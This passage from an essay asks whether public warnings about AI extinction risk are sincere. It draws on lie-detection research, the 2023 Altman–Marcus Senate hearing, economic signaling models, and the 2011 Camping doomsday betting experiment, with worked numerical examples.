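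Looking for a gifted judge doesn't help much either. Studies that report accuracy of about 70% tend to include few judgements, so luck can affect their results more. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later analysis by the same researchers, in which the best individual scored about 75%, no higher than the best score that guessing alone would have produced. Experience doesn't seem to help. In 20 comparisons using the same recordings, people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, psychiatrists and auditors, did no better than anyone else.

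Many people will feel that their own experience of judging character contradicts this, perhaps partly because most of what they hear is true. Bond and DePaulo estimate that judges with the usual bias towards belief would be right about 60% of the time where almost nobody lies, and about 48% of the time where almost everybody does. Outside the laboratory, people probably believe even more of what they hear, because nobody asks them to decide whether it is true. Someone who trusts nearly everyone and lives among honest people will nearly always be right, and may mistake this for skill at judging character.

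### Why the face gives so little away

In 1969 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed that liars "leak" the feelings they are trying to hide. They expected the leaks to appear mostly in the legs and feet, since people control their faces more carefully. Bond and DePaulo tested part of this by comparing studies that showed judges only the speaker's face with studies that showed only the body. Judges did no better than chance with either.

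Observers judged sincerity correctly 50.5% of the time from silent video, 53% from sound alone and 54% from video with sound. In experiments that compared formats directly, people did better with a transcript than with silent video, and no worse than with the full recording. Someone who wants to know whether an executive means what he says about extinction therefore loses little by reading the interview instead of watching it.

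Observers may do so poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few signs to find. Levine (2018) supports the first explanation, describing a worldwide belief that liars avoid eye contact. But *Cues to Deception*, a 2003 review by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that most had no connection with it and the rest were generally weak. Timothy Luke argued in *Lessons from Pinocchio* (2019) that even these may be weaker than they look. Many of the signs were measured in only a few small studies, and small studies are more likely to be published if they find something, so the average of the published results tends to be too high.

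*Why do lie-catchers fail?* tested the two explanations by comparing the signs that go with lying with the signs that make people suspect it. The two sets overlap a good deal, so the main problem is that the signs are weak. The paper also found that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with being deceptive (a correlation of 0.59). This can mislead anyone judging AI companies, because a chief executive has usually had years of practice at seeming competent, while a researcher giving her first television interview may hesitate and contradict herself even though she means every word.

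The missing-mood argument also requires the listener to know what the speaker feels, and reading emotions is a different task from spotting lies. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the evidence on faces by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But it also found that angry people often do something else with their faces, and that people scowl when they aren't angry, for example when concentrating. The review found similar problems with the expressions usually taken to show fear and sadness. Musk may have stared at the table because he was dejected, or because he was trying to remember what he had told the governors.

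Going from a face to an emotion and then from the emotion to a belief loses information at both steps. Suppose that 60% of people who believe in an AI catastrophe feel afraid while discussing it, against 20% of those who don't. Suppose also that 30% of frightened people look frightened, against 10% of people who are not. (All four figures are invented.) Knowing for certain that the speaker was afraid would give a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. For somebody who only sees a frightened face, the calculation is:

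probability of the face if she believes = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22

probability of the face if she does not = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14

likelihood ratio = 0.22 / 0.14 ≈ 1.6

In this example, fear is good evidence of belief, and a fearful face is equally good evidence of fear. Yet seeing a fearful face raises a listener's confidence that the speaker believes what they say from 50% to only 61%. Seeing a calm face lowers it from 50% to 48%.

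### Speakers who badly want to be believed

The students in these experiments usually have little at stake, and critics have long said that serious lies should be easier to detect. In 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, motivation did make lies slightly easier to tell from truths. Across the whole literature, though, detection was not clearly better in studies with motivated speakers. Bond and DePaulo also report that detection rates for high-stakes lies are within a few points of 50%.

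The clearer effect of motivation is that speakers, honest and dishonest taken together, look less honest. On silent video, viewers judged 54% of unmotivated speakers truthful but only 47% of motivated ones. Bond and DePaulo's explanation is that people expect a liar to look guilty and tormented, to fidget and to struggle to speak. A truthful person who is desperate to be believed may look the same way. Motivation made no difference to how truthful people sounded, which is another reason to listen to a recording without watching it.

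Yudkowsky and Soares present visible nervousness as a sign that AI researchers are worried, but viewers may take it as a sign of lying. This puts researchers who warn of extinction at a disadvantage, because the more they care about persuading viewers, the more nervous they will probably look.

In experiments that gave some speakers time to plan, observers found it harder to tell lies from truths when the statements were planned, and planned statements seemed somewhat more truthful. Comparisons between different studies were less consistent, and in one, planned statements seemed less truthful. A chief executive who has given the same warning at dozens of events is better prepared than a student in a laboratory. If he never believed the warning, repeating it may also have made him feel less awkward about saying it.

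According to Levine's truth-default theory, people normally accept what they hear without considering whether it is false, unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with known facts. He argues that most liars show nothing useful in their manner, but a few are so transparent that almost anyone could catch them. These few would explain why observers do slightly better than chance. In ordinary life, people usually discover a lie later, from a document, a confession or another person's account.

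If Levine is right that a few liars are transparent, seeing a speaker give himself away is much stronger evidence than seeing no giveaway. Suppose that one insincere speaker in ten gives himself away completely and the other nine look exactly like honest people. A giveaway would then prove insincerity, but its absence would favor sincerity by a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, raising confidence in the speaker from 50% to 53%. People who reach the top of a large company are probably not among the transparent few, so the ratio for their smooth delivery would be even lower.

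Many listeners no longer start by trusting AI companies, but this doesn't make them better judges of sincerity. Across the studies that Bond and DePaulo collected, the groups who caught more lies also disbelieved more honest people, mostly because they were more willing to call someone a liar. A reader who assumes that every warning from an AI company is marketing will catch all the insincere warnings but will also dismiss all the sincere ones.

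### Grieving relatives and earnings calls

The best argument for watching faces comes from a study of people who had a great deal to lose, rather than students. In *Cry Me a River*, Leanne ten Brinke and Stephen Porter analysed the faces and words of people pleading on television for the return of a missing relative. Some of them had killed the relative and were later convicted. The killers were less successful than the genuine pleaders at looking sad, and their faces showed traces of surprise and happiness. They also said less and spoke more tentatively.

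The study's task was to predict whether the pleader had killed the missing person. This is close to judging sincerity, since a killer who begs for his wife's return doesn't mean it. The correct answers came from criminal cases, so they didn't depend on anyone's impression of the recording. This makes the study better evidence than another experiment in which students lie about their opinions.

Even so, the finding is hard to apply to AI executives. The pleaders were ordinary people on camera, perhaps on the worst day of their lives, and the guilty ones had to hide what they had done while faking extreme grief. An executive who privately thinks the risk of extinction is negligible only has to hide a doubt, and his audience expects him to be composed. The researchers also studied the recordings closely, whereas a viewer hears a speech once. A pattern that separates one set of killers from one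 set of innocent relatives also has to work on new cases before anyone should rely on it.

In *The Power of Voice*, William Mayew and Mohan Venkatachalam ran commercial voice-analysis software on recordings of earnings calls, in which executives answer questions from financial analysts. The software rated how much positive and negative emotion was in the executives' voices. These ratings helped predict the companies' later performance, especially when the analysts had pressed the executives hard.

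The voices of practised speakers can reveal something their words leave out. But Mayew and Venkatachalam used executives' voices to predict company results, and didn't identify which executives believed their own statements. An executive can sound gloomy about the next quarter while being honest about it, and another may sound cheerful because he sincerely believes a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

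It also depends on the executives knowing something the market doesn't, such as the state of the order book. The head of an AI laboratory has no such inside knowledge about extinction. His voice could show at most how worried he is, and he may be worried about something other than extinction, such as the share price.

### Lie detection by software

Software can examine every frame and syllable without getting tired or being charmed by the speaker, but it lacks good examples to learn from. Someone has to label the recordings as honest or dishonest, and the labels usually come from experiments like those above or from court cases. If manner carries little information about honesty, extra computing won't find much more in it, although software could still do better by checking what a speaker says against other evidence.

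Language models also have trouble setting the right level of suspicion. In *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (2025), David Markowitz and Levine gave AI judges recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. When the recordings came from short interrogations, the models labeled most of the speakers as liars. They caught many lies this way, but also misclassified a large share of the honest speakers. Human judges usually make the opposite error and believe too many liars.

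A fair test on AI executives would need recordings of experienced public speakers whose real opinions came out later, perhaps in private emails disclosed in a lawsuit or in a politician's diary not written for publication. A language model taking the test would also have to judge the speakers without knowing who they were. A model that recognises Altman has probably read many arguments about whether he is honest, so its judgment of a clip of him may mostly repeat his reputation.

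### Gary Marcus and Sam Altman

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified at a Senate hearing on AI. Beside him sat Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience and a well-known critic of AI. Marcus was an unlikely person to vouch for Altman. He told TechCrunch that week that he considered existing AI a threat to democracy but not to humanity's survival.

According to a rush transcript of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Later in the same round, Marcus said that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators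 what was. When Blumenthal let him respond, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many different ways. He didn't mention extinction in that answer.

Near the end of the hearing, Altman urged the senators to spend time on the dangers of more capable systems as well as current ones, and Blumenthal agreed that Altman cared "deeply and intensely". Marcus then said for the record that he was sitting closer to Altman than he ever had except once, and that Altman's "sincerity in talking about those fears is very apparent physically". He said this did not come across on a television screen.

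Marcus had just caught Altman avoiding a question, so he was paying attention, and he had no evident reason to flatter Altman. Researchers have tested his claim that being there in person reveals what a recording doesn't. Bond and DePaulo found 11 studies that compared people talking to a speaker with outsiders judging the same speaker. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. In the five studies that measured trust, the people talking to the speaker were more inclined to believe the speaker.

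The averages from the wider literature allow a rough estimate of what such a verdict is worth. People judging someone they were talking to called about 65% of statements truthful and were right about 52% of the time. If half of the statements were lies, these people must have accepted about 67.6% of the truths and 63.0% of the lies:

likelihood ratio = 0.676 / 0.630 ≈ 1.07

That would raise a listener's confidence from 50% to 52%. The figure is only a rough guide, because the two averages come from somewhat different sets of studies and Marcus was sitting next to Altman, not questioning him. But it doesn't suggest that sitting close to someone makes their sincerity easier to judge.

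Altman convinced others in the room besides Marcus. Blumenthal closed the hearing by calling the witnesses' willingness to take part in making rules "genuine and authentic". According to TechCrunch, Senator John Kennedy was so charmed that he asked Altman to choose his own regulators. They had all watched the same testimony, so their agreement adds little evidence of Altman's sincerity beyond any one person's impression.

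Marcus later changed his mind. The next year he warned the public against Altman in a Guardian column, Marcus (2024), *OpenAI's Sam Altman is becoming one of the most powerful people*. On the second anniversary of the hearing, he asked whether Altman had meant anything he said there. Marcus (2025), *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, wrote, "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have." He now thought Altman was extremely good at working out what people wanted to hear and telling them that.

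One of his reasons was Altman's answer when Kennedy asked him whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance, had no equity in OpenAI, and did the job because he loved it. Marcus objects that Altman held an indirect stake through the start-up investor Y Combinator and did not mention owning the OpenAI Startup Fund, which he later gave up under pressure. If Marcus is right, the answer misled the senators mostly by what it left out. Researchers who study lying in the laboratory usually ask people to say something false, so their results are even less help in judging a speaker who selects his facts carefully.

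Marcus's other reasons concern regulation. While Altman was telling Congress that he supported it, OpenAI was lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI Act. Two years later, according to a summary quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Altman told the Senate that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Marcus also cites two new books, by the journalists Keach Hagey and Karen Hao, which report in detail on why OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023.

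Marcus changed his mind after learning about investments and lobbying and seeing what Altman did when the politics changed, not after noticing a missed twitch in the recording. Levine would expect people to change their minds this way. The lobbying is better evidence about the 2023 testimony than the later reversal is, because it was going on at the same time. Altman could have honestly changed his mind in the two years before the reversal.

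Still, these discoveries mostly concern Altman's finances and his support for regulation, while Marcus had vouched for Altman's fears. Someone can fear AI and still want to keep regulators away from his company, particularly if he trusts himself more than he trusts them. Marcus may have been right in 2023 that Altman was afraid, but wrong to infer that he was candid about everything else.

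## When a costly action separates believers from non-believers

Marcus changed his mind about Altman after learning about Altman's investments and his company's lobbying. Most people would agree that conduct is better evidence than a sincere manner, because conduct is costly. But a high cost alone doesn't make an action informative. Economists worked out what else is needed while studying how employers choose between job applicants.

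### Spence's job applicants

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers an employer who can't tell good workers from poor ones until some time after hiring them. In his main example, a poor worker produces 1, a good worker produces 2, and education doesn't make either more productive. An amount y of education costs a poor worker y and a good worker y/2, counting time and drudgery as well as money. The employer believes that anyone with at least y* of education is a good worker, so he pays those people 2 and everyone else 1.

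The reward for getting educated is therefore 1, the difference between the two wages. Good workers will study if it costs them less than the reward, and poor workers won't bother if it costs them more:

y*/2 < 1 < y*

If the employer asks for 1.5 units, the cost is 0.75 for a good worker and 1.5 for a poor one, and either would gain 1. Only the good workers study, so the employer turns out to be right about them. Economists call this a separating outcome. In a pooling outcome, both kinds of worker behave alike and the employer learns nothing.

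The same reasoning applies to people who warn about AI, with believers in place of good workers. An action separates believers from non-believers if the reward for convincing people is greater than the action's cost to believers but less than its cost to non-believers. An action that costs both groups the same can't separate them, however high that cost is.

Spence also shows that a requirement can persist even when meeting it conveys no information. Suppose half the workers are good, and the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is poor, paying those people 1 and everyone else the average, 1.5. Even a poor worker earns 0.5 more by spending 0.4 on education, so everybody studies and the employer still can't tell good workers from poor ones. Public safety pledges could easily work the same way. If refusing to sign makes a company look reckless and signing requires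 little, both worried and unworried executives will sign.

Actions also come in fixed sizes. In Spence's example, if the only amounts of education available were one unit and three, good workers would have no way to stand out. Three units would cost them 1.5, more than the reward, and one unit is cheap enough for poor workers to match. An employee who fears AI may have a similar problem. She can sign an open letter, which colleagues who don't share her fear could also sign, or give up her career, which may be more than she is willing to sacrifice.

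Spence's employer eventually sees how well people work, and he changes his requirements if they fail to pick out the good workers. But the public can't observe what a former AI researcher really believes, so if it has the wrong idea of which sacrifices non-believers would make, nothing is likely to correct it.

### What free talk can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without penalty, whether or not it is true. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyse a speaker who knows something that a listener needs to know, when the two want slightly different things. They find that the speaker can credibly say only which of several broad ranges the truth lies in.

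A standard example shows why. The size of some danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the speaker knows it. Listeners want to match their response to the danger, but the speaker wants a response 0.1 stronger than that. If listeners believed his exact figures, he would add 0.1 to each, so they don't believe them. But he can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.3. Listeners who hear "below" respond at 0.15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above" respond at 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, he would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so he has no reason to lie. For smaller dangers he prefers the weaker response, and for larger ones the stronger. If he wanted a response at least 0.25 stronger than the listeners did, nothing he said would be informative.

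Crawford and Sobel show that talk can convey more when the speaker's and listener's preferences are more alike. A safety researcher advising a close friend on whether to join her company can therefore tell him a good deal just by talking. A chief executive addressing legislators can tell them less, especially since they may not know whether his interests lead him to overstate the risk or understate it.

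People who expect to speak again also have more reason to be truthful, because they have a reputation to protect. Spence says he is modelling applicants who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for accuracy. The cost of education makes their signals credible, as a reputation would for somebody more prominent. The head of an AI company has a reputation to lose, but false statements about his own beliefs are hard to expose, so the risk of losing it may not restrain him much.

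### An employee with shares worth 1,000

Suppose that an employee of an AI company would forfeit shares worth 1,000 if she resigned and warned the public. (The figures are invented.) If she doesn't believe in the danger, resigning costs her the full 1,000. If she expects a 50% chance of a catastrophe that would make the shares worthless, they are worth only 500 to her. Suppose that she would also pay 300 to stop contributing to the catastrophe:

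cost to a non-believer = 1,000

cost to a believer = 0.5 × 1,000 − 300 = 200

Speaking out may bring her fame, fees or a better job. If those rewards are worth 400 to her, resigning leaves her 200 ahead if she is a believer and 600 behind if she is not. Only a believer would resign, so her resignation shows that she believes. If the rewards are worth 1,200, she would resign either way, and her resignation doesn't show whether she believes.

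When the rewards are worth less than 200, everybody stays. Even a believer in this example needs some benefit before she will leave, yet critics often treat any benefit to a whistleblower as discrediting. They should ask whether the benefit would have been enough to make someone who didn't believe the warning leave.

Real employees differ in ways the example leaves out. Some non-believers are bored with the job or have a better offer, so they lose little by leaving. If all believers and one in ten non-believers resigned, the likelihood ratio would be 10, which makes a resignation strong evidence of belief but not proof.

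The gap between the two costs also depends on timing. If a believer expects the catastrophe in ten years but can sell the shares next year, they are worth nearly 1,000 to her, as they would be to a non-believer. Her cost rises to about 700, and it is lower than a non-believer's only because she would pay 300 to stop contributing. Timing also affects the rewards, since a book contract that pays over many years is worth less to somebody who doubts there will be many years.

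A lower credence narrows the gap further. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, close to the figure Hubinger gave, values the shares at 900. If the amount she would pay to stop contributing falls in proportion, from 300 to 60, resigning costs her 840. With a reward of 400, she would stay, as the non-believers would. Only a reward between 840 and 1,000 would separate her from them, and nobody outside the company could estimate the reward that precisely. In this example, resignation can identify only people who are very alarmed, and staying is no sign that a person was insincere about 10%.

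A believer may think that her presence makes the company safer. If she would pay 300 to keep working there, leaving costs her 500 + 300 = 800, so she too will turn down a reward of 400. The people who stay will include her as well as the mildly worried and the unconvinced.

### Donations, resignations and pledges

Governments have the same difficulty as job applicants, because a state that is bluffing can make the same threat as one that would go to war. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to make such a threat credible. Leaders sink costs when they pay for something in advance, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they back down, for example by committing themselves in front of voters who would punish a retreat. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts how the economist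 Thomas Schelling had already applied the idea of tied hands to American promises to defend other countries.

A donation to AI safety research is a sunk cost, since the donor can't get the money back. Resigning is also mostly a sunk cost, because the employee forfeits shares and pay, but it ties her hands a little if she condemns the company so publicly that going back would embarrass her. A binding pledge, such as a company's promise to stop training if its models pass some danger threshold, costs nothing on the day the company signs it but ties the company's hands.

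In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) argues that Fearon's pair is incomplete. Costs may fall now or later, and they may or may not depend on whether the person follows through, which makes four combinations. Quek calls a cost that falls later, whether or not the person follows through, an instalment cost. A promise to give away a tenth of one's salary every year roughly fits, although listeners may doubt that the payments will continue. Quek also adds the reducible cost, which a person incurs now but can offset by following through. His example is someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. An engineer who spends a year retraining in safety research before leaving her old job incurs a similar cost, since the year is largely wasted if she stays.

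Fearon's signals are meant to show resolve, or what someone will do, and tying hands can be a poor way to show what someone believes about the world. Suppose a company is considering a pledge to stop training if its models pass a danger threshold, and stopping would cost it 1,000. An executive who sees a 50% chance that the models will pass the threshold expects the pledge to cost 500, less whatever he thinks a pause would be worth. An executive who sees a 1% chance expects it to cost about 10, so the sceptic may well find it easier to sign. If the penalty for breaking the pledge is severe, his signature does suggest that the company would keep its word, but not that he thinks it will ever have to stop training. The pledge would reveal more about his beliefs if, like a bet, it made him pay when the danger failed to appear.

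In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. He admits that this is puzzling, because real leaders do bluff. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) offers one possible explanation. Mobilising troops costs money regardless of the outcome, and it also ties hands by improving the odds of winning a war. Bluffing can occur in his model, which includes both effects. Few real resignations or corporate promises are purely one kind of signal either, so it would be rash to conclude from Fearon's result that they can't be bluffs.

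### What a sacrifice may show instead

Suppose an observer knows that most people would not have made a particular sacrifice. He still has to decide what is unusual about the person who made it. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), give a model of this problem for good deeds such as volunteering and giving blood. People differ in how much they care about the cause, how much they care about money and how much they care about their image. Each of them contributes up to the point where

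cost of giving a little more = concern for the cause + value of the material reward + gain in reputation

Observers see only how much the person gave, which reflects the sum of the three motives on the right. A material reward makes it harder to pick out concern for the cause. In the simplest version, everyone cares equally about reputation, and a person's concern for the cause is unrelated to his taste for money. If people also vary as much in one as in the other, the share of an unusually large contribution that observers should put down to unusual concern is

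share = 1 / (1 + y²)

where y is the reward per unit contributed. With no reward the share is 1, so the contribution reveals the giver's concern exactly. At a reward of 1 it is a half and at 2 only a fifth. Bénabou and Tirole also cite earlier work by Jerker Denrell, who showed that side benefits can destroy a separating outcome altogether, as the reward of 1,200 did for the employee.

Experimental evidence suggests that people notice when payment makes the motive for a good deed less clear. Bénabou and Tirole discuss a study by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed. When the researchers offered about $7, only 30% did, but 53% agreed when donors could pass the money to a cancer charity. The men's responses changed much less. Bénabou and Tirole can explain this if women care more than men about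 appearing compassionate, to themselves or to others, but the study doesn't establish that they do.

Publicity has a similar effect to payment. Some people care much more about their image than others, so the more visible a good deed is, the more observers should suspect that the person doing it wanted to be seen. Anonymous gifts avoid this suspicion. Bénabou and Tirole report that they typically make up less than 1% of donations and that people widely consider them the most admirable. A researcher who wants to warn the public can't easily copy anonymous donors. Resigning silently would be better evidence of her sincerity if people heard about it, but it wouldn't warn them.

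Wealth also makes a sacrifice harder to interpret, because, as Bénabou and Tirole note, indifference to money may just be a sign of having plenty. Suppose that a non-believer is so rich that losing shares worth 1,000 bothers him no more than losing 300 would bother the employee in the example. Public admiration worth 400 to him is then enough to make him leave. Outsiders therefore need to know what fraction of a person's wealth a sacrifice represents, not just the amount. Even the fraction can mislead, because a billionaire who gives away half of his fortune can still afford almost anything he wants.

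Concern for the cause is itself a mixture. How much someone will give up to avoid contributing to a catastrophe depends on how likely she thinks it is and on how much she minds. The believer in the example had a credence of 0.5 and would pay 300. Compare her with a colleague who has a credence of only 0.05 but would pay 750:

cost of leaving = 0.95 × 1,000 − 750 = 200

The two women will resign at the same reward. The colleague minds a given chance of catastrophe 25 times as much, perhaps because she counts all the people who would otherwise live in the future. A third employee might resign with a credence of zero, because she objects to the company's military contracts and would pay 800 to have nothing to do with them. Outsiders who used these resignations to measure credence would be badly wrong about at least two of the three. They can partly correct for this by looking at what each person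 gave up before she became worried about AI. Someone who has always sacrificed money for her principles may have only a modest fear of catastrophe.

### Honest signals can be cheap

Biologists have argued for decades over whether honest signals must be wasteful. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle to explain features such as the peacock's tail. He argued that females can trust the tail as a sign of quality because only a healthy male can survive carrying such a burden. Many biologists doubted the principle until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that seemed to vindicate it.

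Critics reply that the mathematics supports a weaker claim. Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó, in *The Handicap Principle: how an erroneous hypothesis became a scientific principle* (2020), argue that signals stay honest because of the trade-off a cheat would face. A signal can be reliable if a cheat would lose more than they gained by faking it, even if the honest sender loses nothing. Michael Lachmann, Számadó and Carl Bergstrom had applied similar reasoning to human language in 2001. Talking takes almost no effort, but it can stay honest if listeners can check what people say and punish liars.

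Spence's model fits the critics' view. In his example, a productive worker has to spend more than 0.5 to stand out, but only because education costs him half as much as it costs a less productive worker. If it cost him a hundredth as much, he could stand out by spending barely more than 0.01. Suppose the employee would pay 600, rather than 300, to stop contributing. Leaving would then cost her 500 − 600 = −100, so she would be better off leaving even without a reward. A non-believer would still lose 1,000. Her resignation would be excellent evidence that something about the work disturbs her, although she would have made no net sacrifice. A resignation can therefore be good evidence even when the person was glad to go, provided that people who didn't share the worry would not have been.

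This also suggests looking for actions that would hurt a fraud far more than an honest person. An executive who let independent historians read all his private messages about AI would lose little if he had told colleagues the same things he told the public, but it could end his career if he had been joking with them about gullible senators. An honest executive might still refuse in order to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy, so a refusal would be weak evidence against him. Agreeing would be much better evidence of sincerity than a large donation from somebody who could easily afford it.

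### How audiences respond to costly conduct

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that people have evolved to pay attention to this kind of evidence. Humans learn most of what they know from others, which leaves them open to manipulation by people who profess things they don't believe. According to Henrich, learners protect themselves by looking for what he calls credibility-enhancing displays, actions a person would be unlikely to take without holding the belief. For example, someone who says a mushroom is safe can eat one. A sincere person gives up nothing by eating it, so these displays need not be sacrifices, although Henrich also uses the idea to explain why fasting and martyrdom help religions spread.

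Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (2018), tested the idea on solar panels. Between 2012 and 2015, a nonprofit ran a campaign in 58 Connecticut towns that used local volunteers to encourage their neighbours to install panels. About a third of the volunteers signed up for panels themselves. Those who did recruited nearly 63% more participants than the other volunteers, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Doing good by doing right*.

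The volunteers chose whether to install panels, so those who did may have been keener or more persuasive. Kraft-Todd and colleagues therefore ran three randomised survey experiments with 1,805 people in total, and found the same effect. They traced it to what participants thought the organiser believed about solar panels, as Henrich's theory predicts. The effect also appeared for four other uncommon behaviours.

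Climate researchers can lose credibility when their conduct seems to contradict their advice. In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber had people read about a researcher who recommended saving energy. Participants found the researcher less credible, and were less inclined to follow the advice, if they learned that the researcher had a large carbon footprint. In a 2019 study, the same three psychologists found that a communicator's large footprint also reduced support for the public policies they advocated. Communicators who had since cut their emissions recovered much of their credibility.

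All of these studies measured persuasion, and none tested whether the audience had judged the speaker's beliefs correctly. A researcher's home energy use has no bearing on whether the climate is warming. It is weak evidence even of what the researcher thinks, since one household's emissions make almost no difference to the climate and a firm believer may see little point in cutting them. An AI engineer whose employer could replace her within a month might reason the same way about resigning. People who know about these findings can also exploit them, so a salesman who cares only about his commission has good reason to put solar panels on his own roof.

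Quek's experiments suggest that small sacrifices may not persuade people at all. He asked 1,707 American adults how likely a country was to carry out a threat of war. He told them that sending the threat involved no cost, a low cost (2 on a scale from 0 to 10) or a high cost (10), and he varied the kind of cost. They rated the threat's credibility from 0 to 6, with these average results:

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
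|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. The differences between low and no cost are small enough to be chance, but Fearon had suggested that a small gesture might fail because it reveals an unwillingness to make a bigger one. Reducible costs, however, helped even when they were low. If the same holds for warnings about AI, a wealthy executive's modest gift to safety research would be no more convincing than no gift, while an engineer's half-finished retraining might persuade people. These are guesses based on a survey about imaginary countries.

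Quek also describes an earlier experiment of his in which he knew which players were more resolved, because he had randomly given some of them more reason to carry out a threat. The more resolved players were more likely to pay to send a signal, so the payment was informative. Yet the players receiving the signals were equally likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid.

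## Bets, savings and investments as measures of belief

Someone who resigns or makes a donation chooses what to give up, so observers have to guess how big a sacrifice it would have been for someone with different beliefs. Economists can avoid some of this guesswork by setting the stakes themselves. They offer a choice between sums of money whose value depends on whether a claim is true, then work out which credence would make the person's choice reasonable. That credence, called a revealed belief, is only as reliable as the assumptions about what the person wants.

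Financial choices are an awkward measure of belief in the end of the world because nobody can spend money afterwards. In 2011 four economists used that fact to test whether a doomsday preacher's followers believed what they said.

### Five dollars before the Rapture

Harold Camping, who ran the American Christian network Family Radio, predicted that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011 and that everyone else would suffer five months of chaos before God destroyed the world. The network spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the date. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) reasoned in *The Economics of Faith* that followers who believed the prediction would regard money payable after 21 May as worthless.

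On 8 and 15 May the researchers recruited 27 people outside a Bible study that Camping led in Alameda, California. They dropped four of this Family Radio group, two because they were only observers and two because they had discussed the experiment with each other, which left 23. For comparison, the researchers recruited 29 people at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect a Judgment Day, but their church refuses to name a date. Those in the sample put the chance of Judgment Day coming in their lifetimes at 40% on average.

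Everyone received $5 in cash for taking part. Each person then chose between a $5 cheque that day and a larger cheque that they could not cash for four weeks. A sheet listed 50 sums from $1 to $500, and participants circled every sum they would rather wait for. Coin tosses decided whether the choice would count, with a 50% chance for some participants and a 6% chance for others. If it counted, the researchers drew one of the 50 sums at random. People who had circled that sum got it in four weeks, and the rest got $5 that day. Participants gained nothing by exaggerating, because their answers decided only whether they accepted the sum drawn, not its size.

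The median Adventist would wait for $7, and the average was about $20. One of Camping's followers would wait for $200, but none of the other 22 would wait for less than $500.

To turn these choices into credences, let x be the sum available now, y the later sum, and p the person's credence that the world will end in between. Let δ be the present value of a dollar that is certain to arrive later, which allows for ordinary impatience. The later payment is then worth δ(1 − p)y, so someone who prefers x must think that

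x ≥ δ(1 − p)y

p ≥ 1 − x/(δy)

The Adventists supply the figure for δ. If $7 in four weeks is worth $5 now, δ is 5/7, or about 0.71. For a follower who would not wait for less than $500:

p ≥ 1 − 5/(0.714 × 500) ≈ 98.6%

The follower who held out for $200 has an implied credence of 96.5%. Augenblick and colleagues show that risk aversion would, if anything, make the true credences higher than these estimates.

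The experiment is good evidence that the followers weren't just professing the prophecy to please one another. They chose in private, and if they had privately expected an ordinary June, much as the man who says there is a dragon in his garage knows which tests it will fail, most of them should have circled the larger sums. The Adventists' answers suggest that neither the instructions nor the delayed cheques put people off choosing those sums, though Camping's followers may have trusted outsiders less.

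However, loyalty to the prophecy cost little. According to Augenblick and colleagues, someone who would wait for anything over $5 could expect $79 if the choice counted. A follower who secretly thought the world would survive, but chose as a believer would, therefore gave up about $74 in that case. Because coin tosses decided whether the choice counted, the average loss was $37 in one group and less than $5 in the other. Many people give that much to a church collection. A follower with real doubts might have paid it to feel loyal to the prophecy, especially if he thought he could lose his salvation by doubting. The two groups chose alike, which suggests that the price didn't matter, but a comparison of only 23 people could easily have missed an effect. Ethics rules prevented the researchers from offering larger sums. The contrast with the Adventists is convincing, but the figure of 98.6%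 is too precise.

After 21 May passed, members of an online forum for believers kept proposing new dates, usually within a day of the last one, until Camping announced on 23 May that a spiritual judgment had taken place. Unlike the dragon's owner, they seem to have needed excuses only after the prediction failed.

The same test would be useless for most people who fear AI. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, puts the chance in the next four weeks at about 0.08%. With that belief, the median Adventist would ask for less than a cent more than her $7. The test worked in 2011 because the followers were nearly certain and the date was days away.

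### Paying for correct answers in surveys

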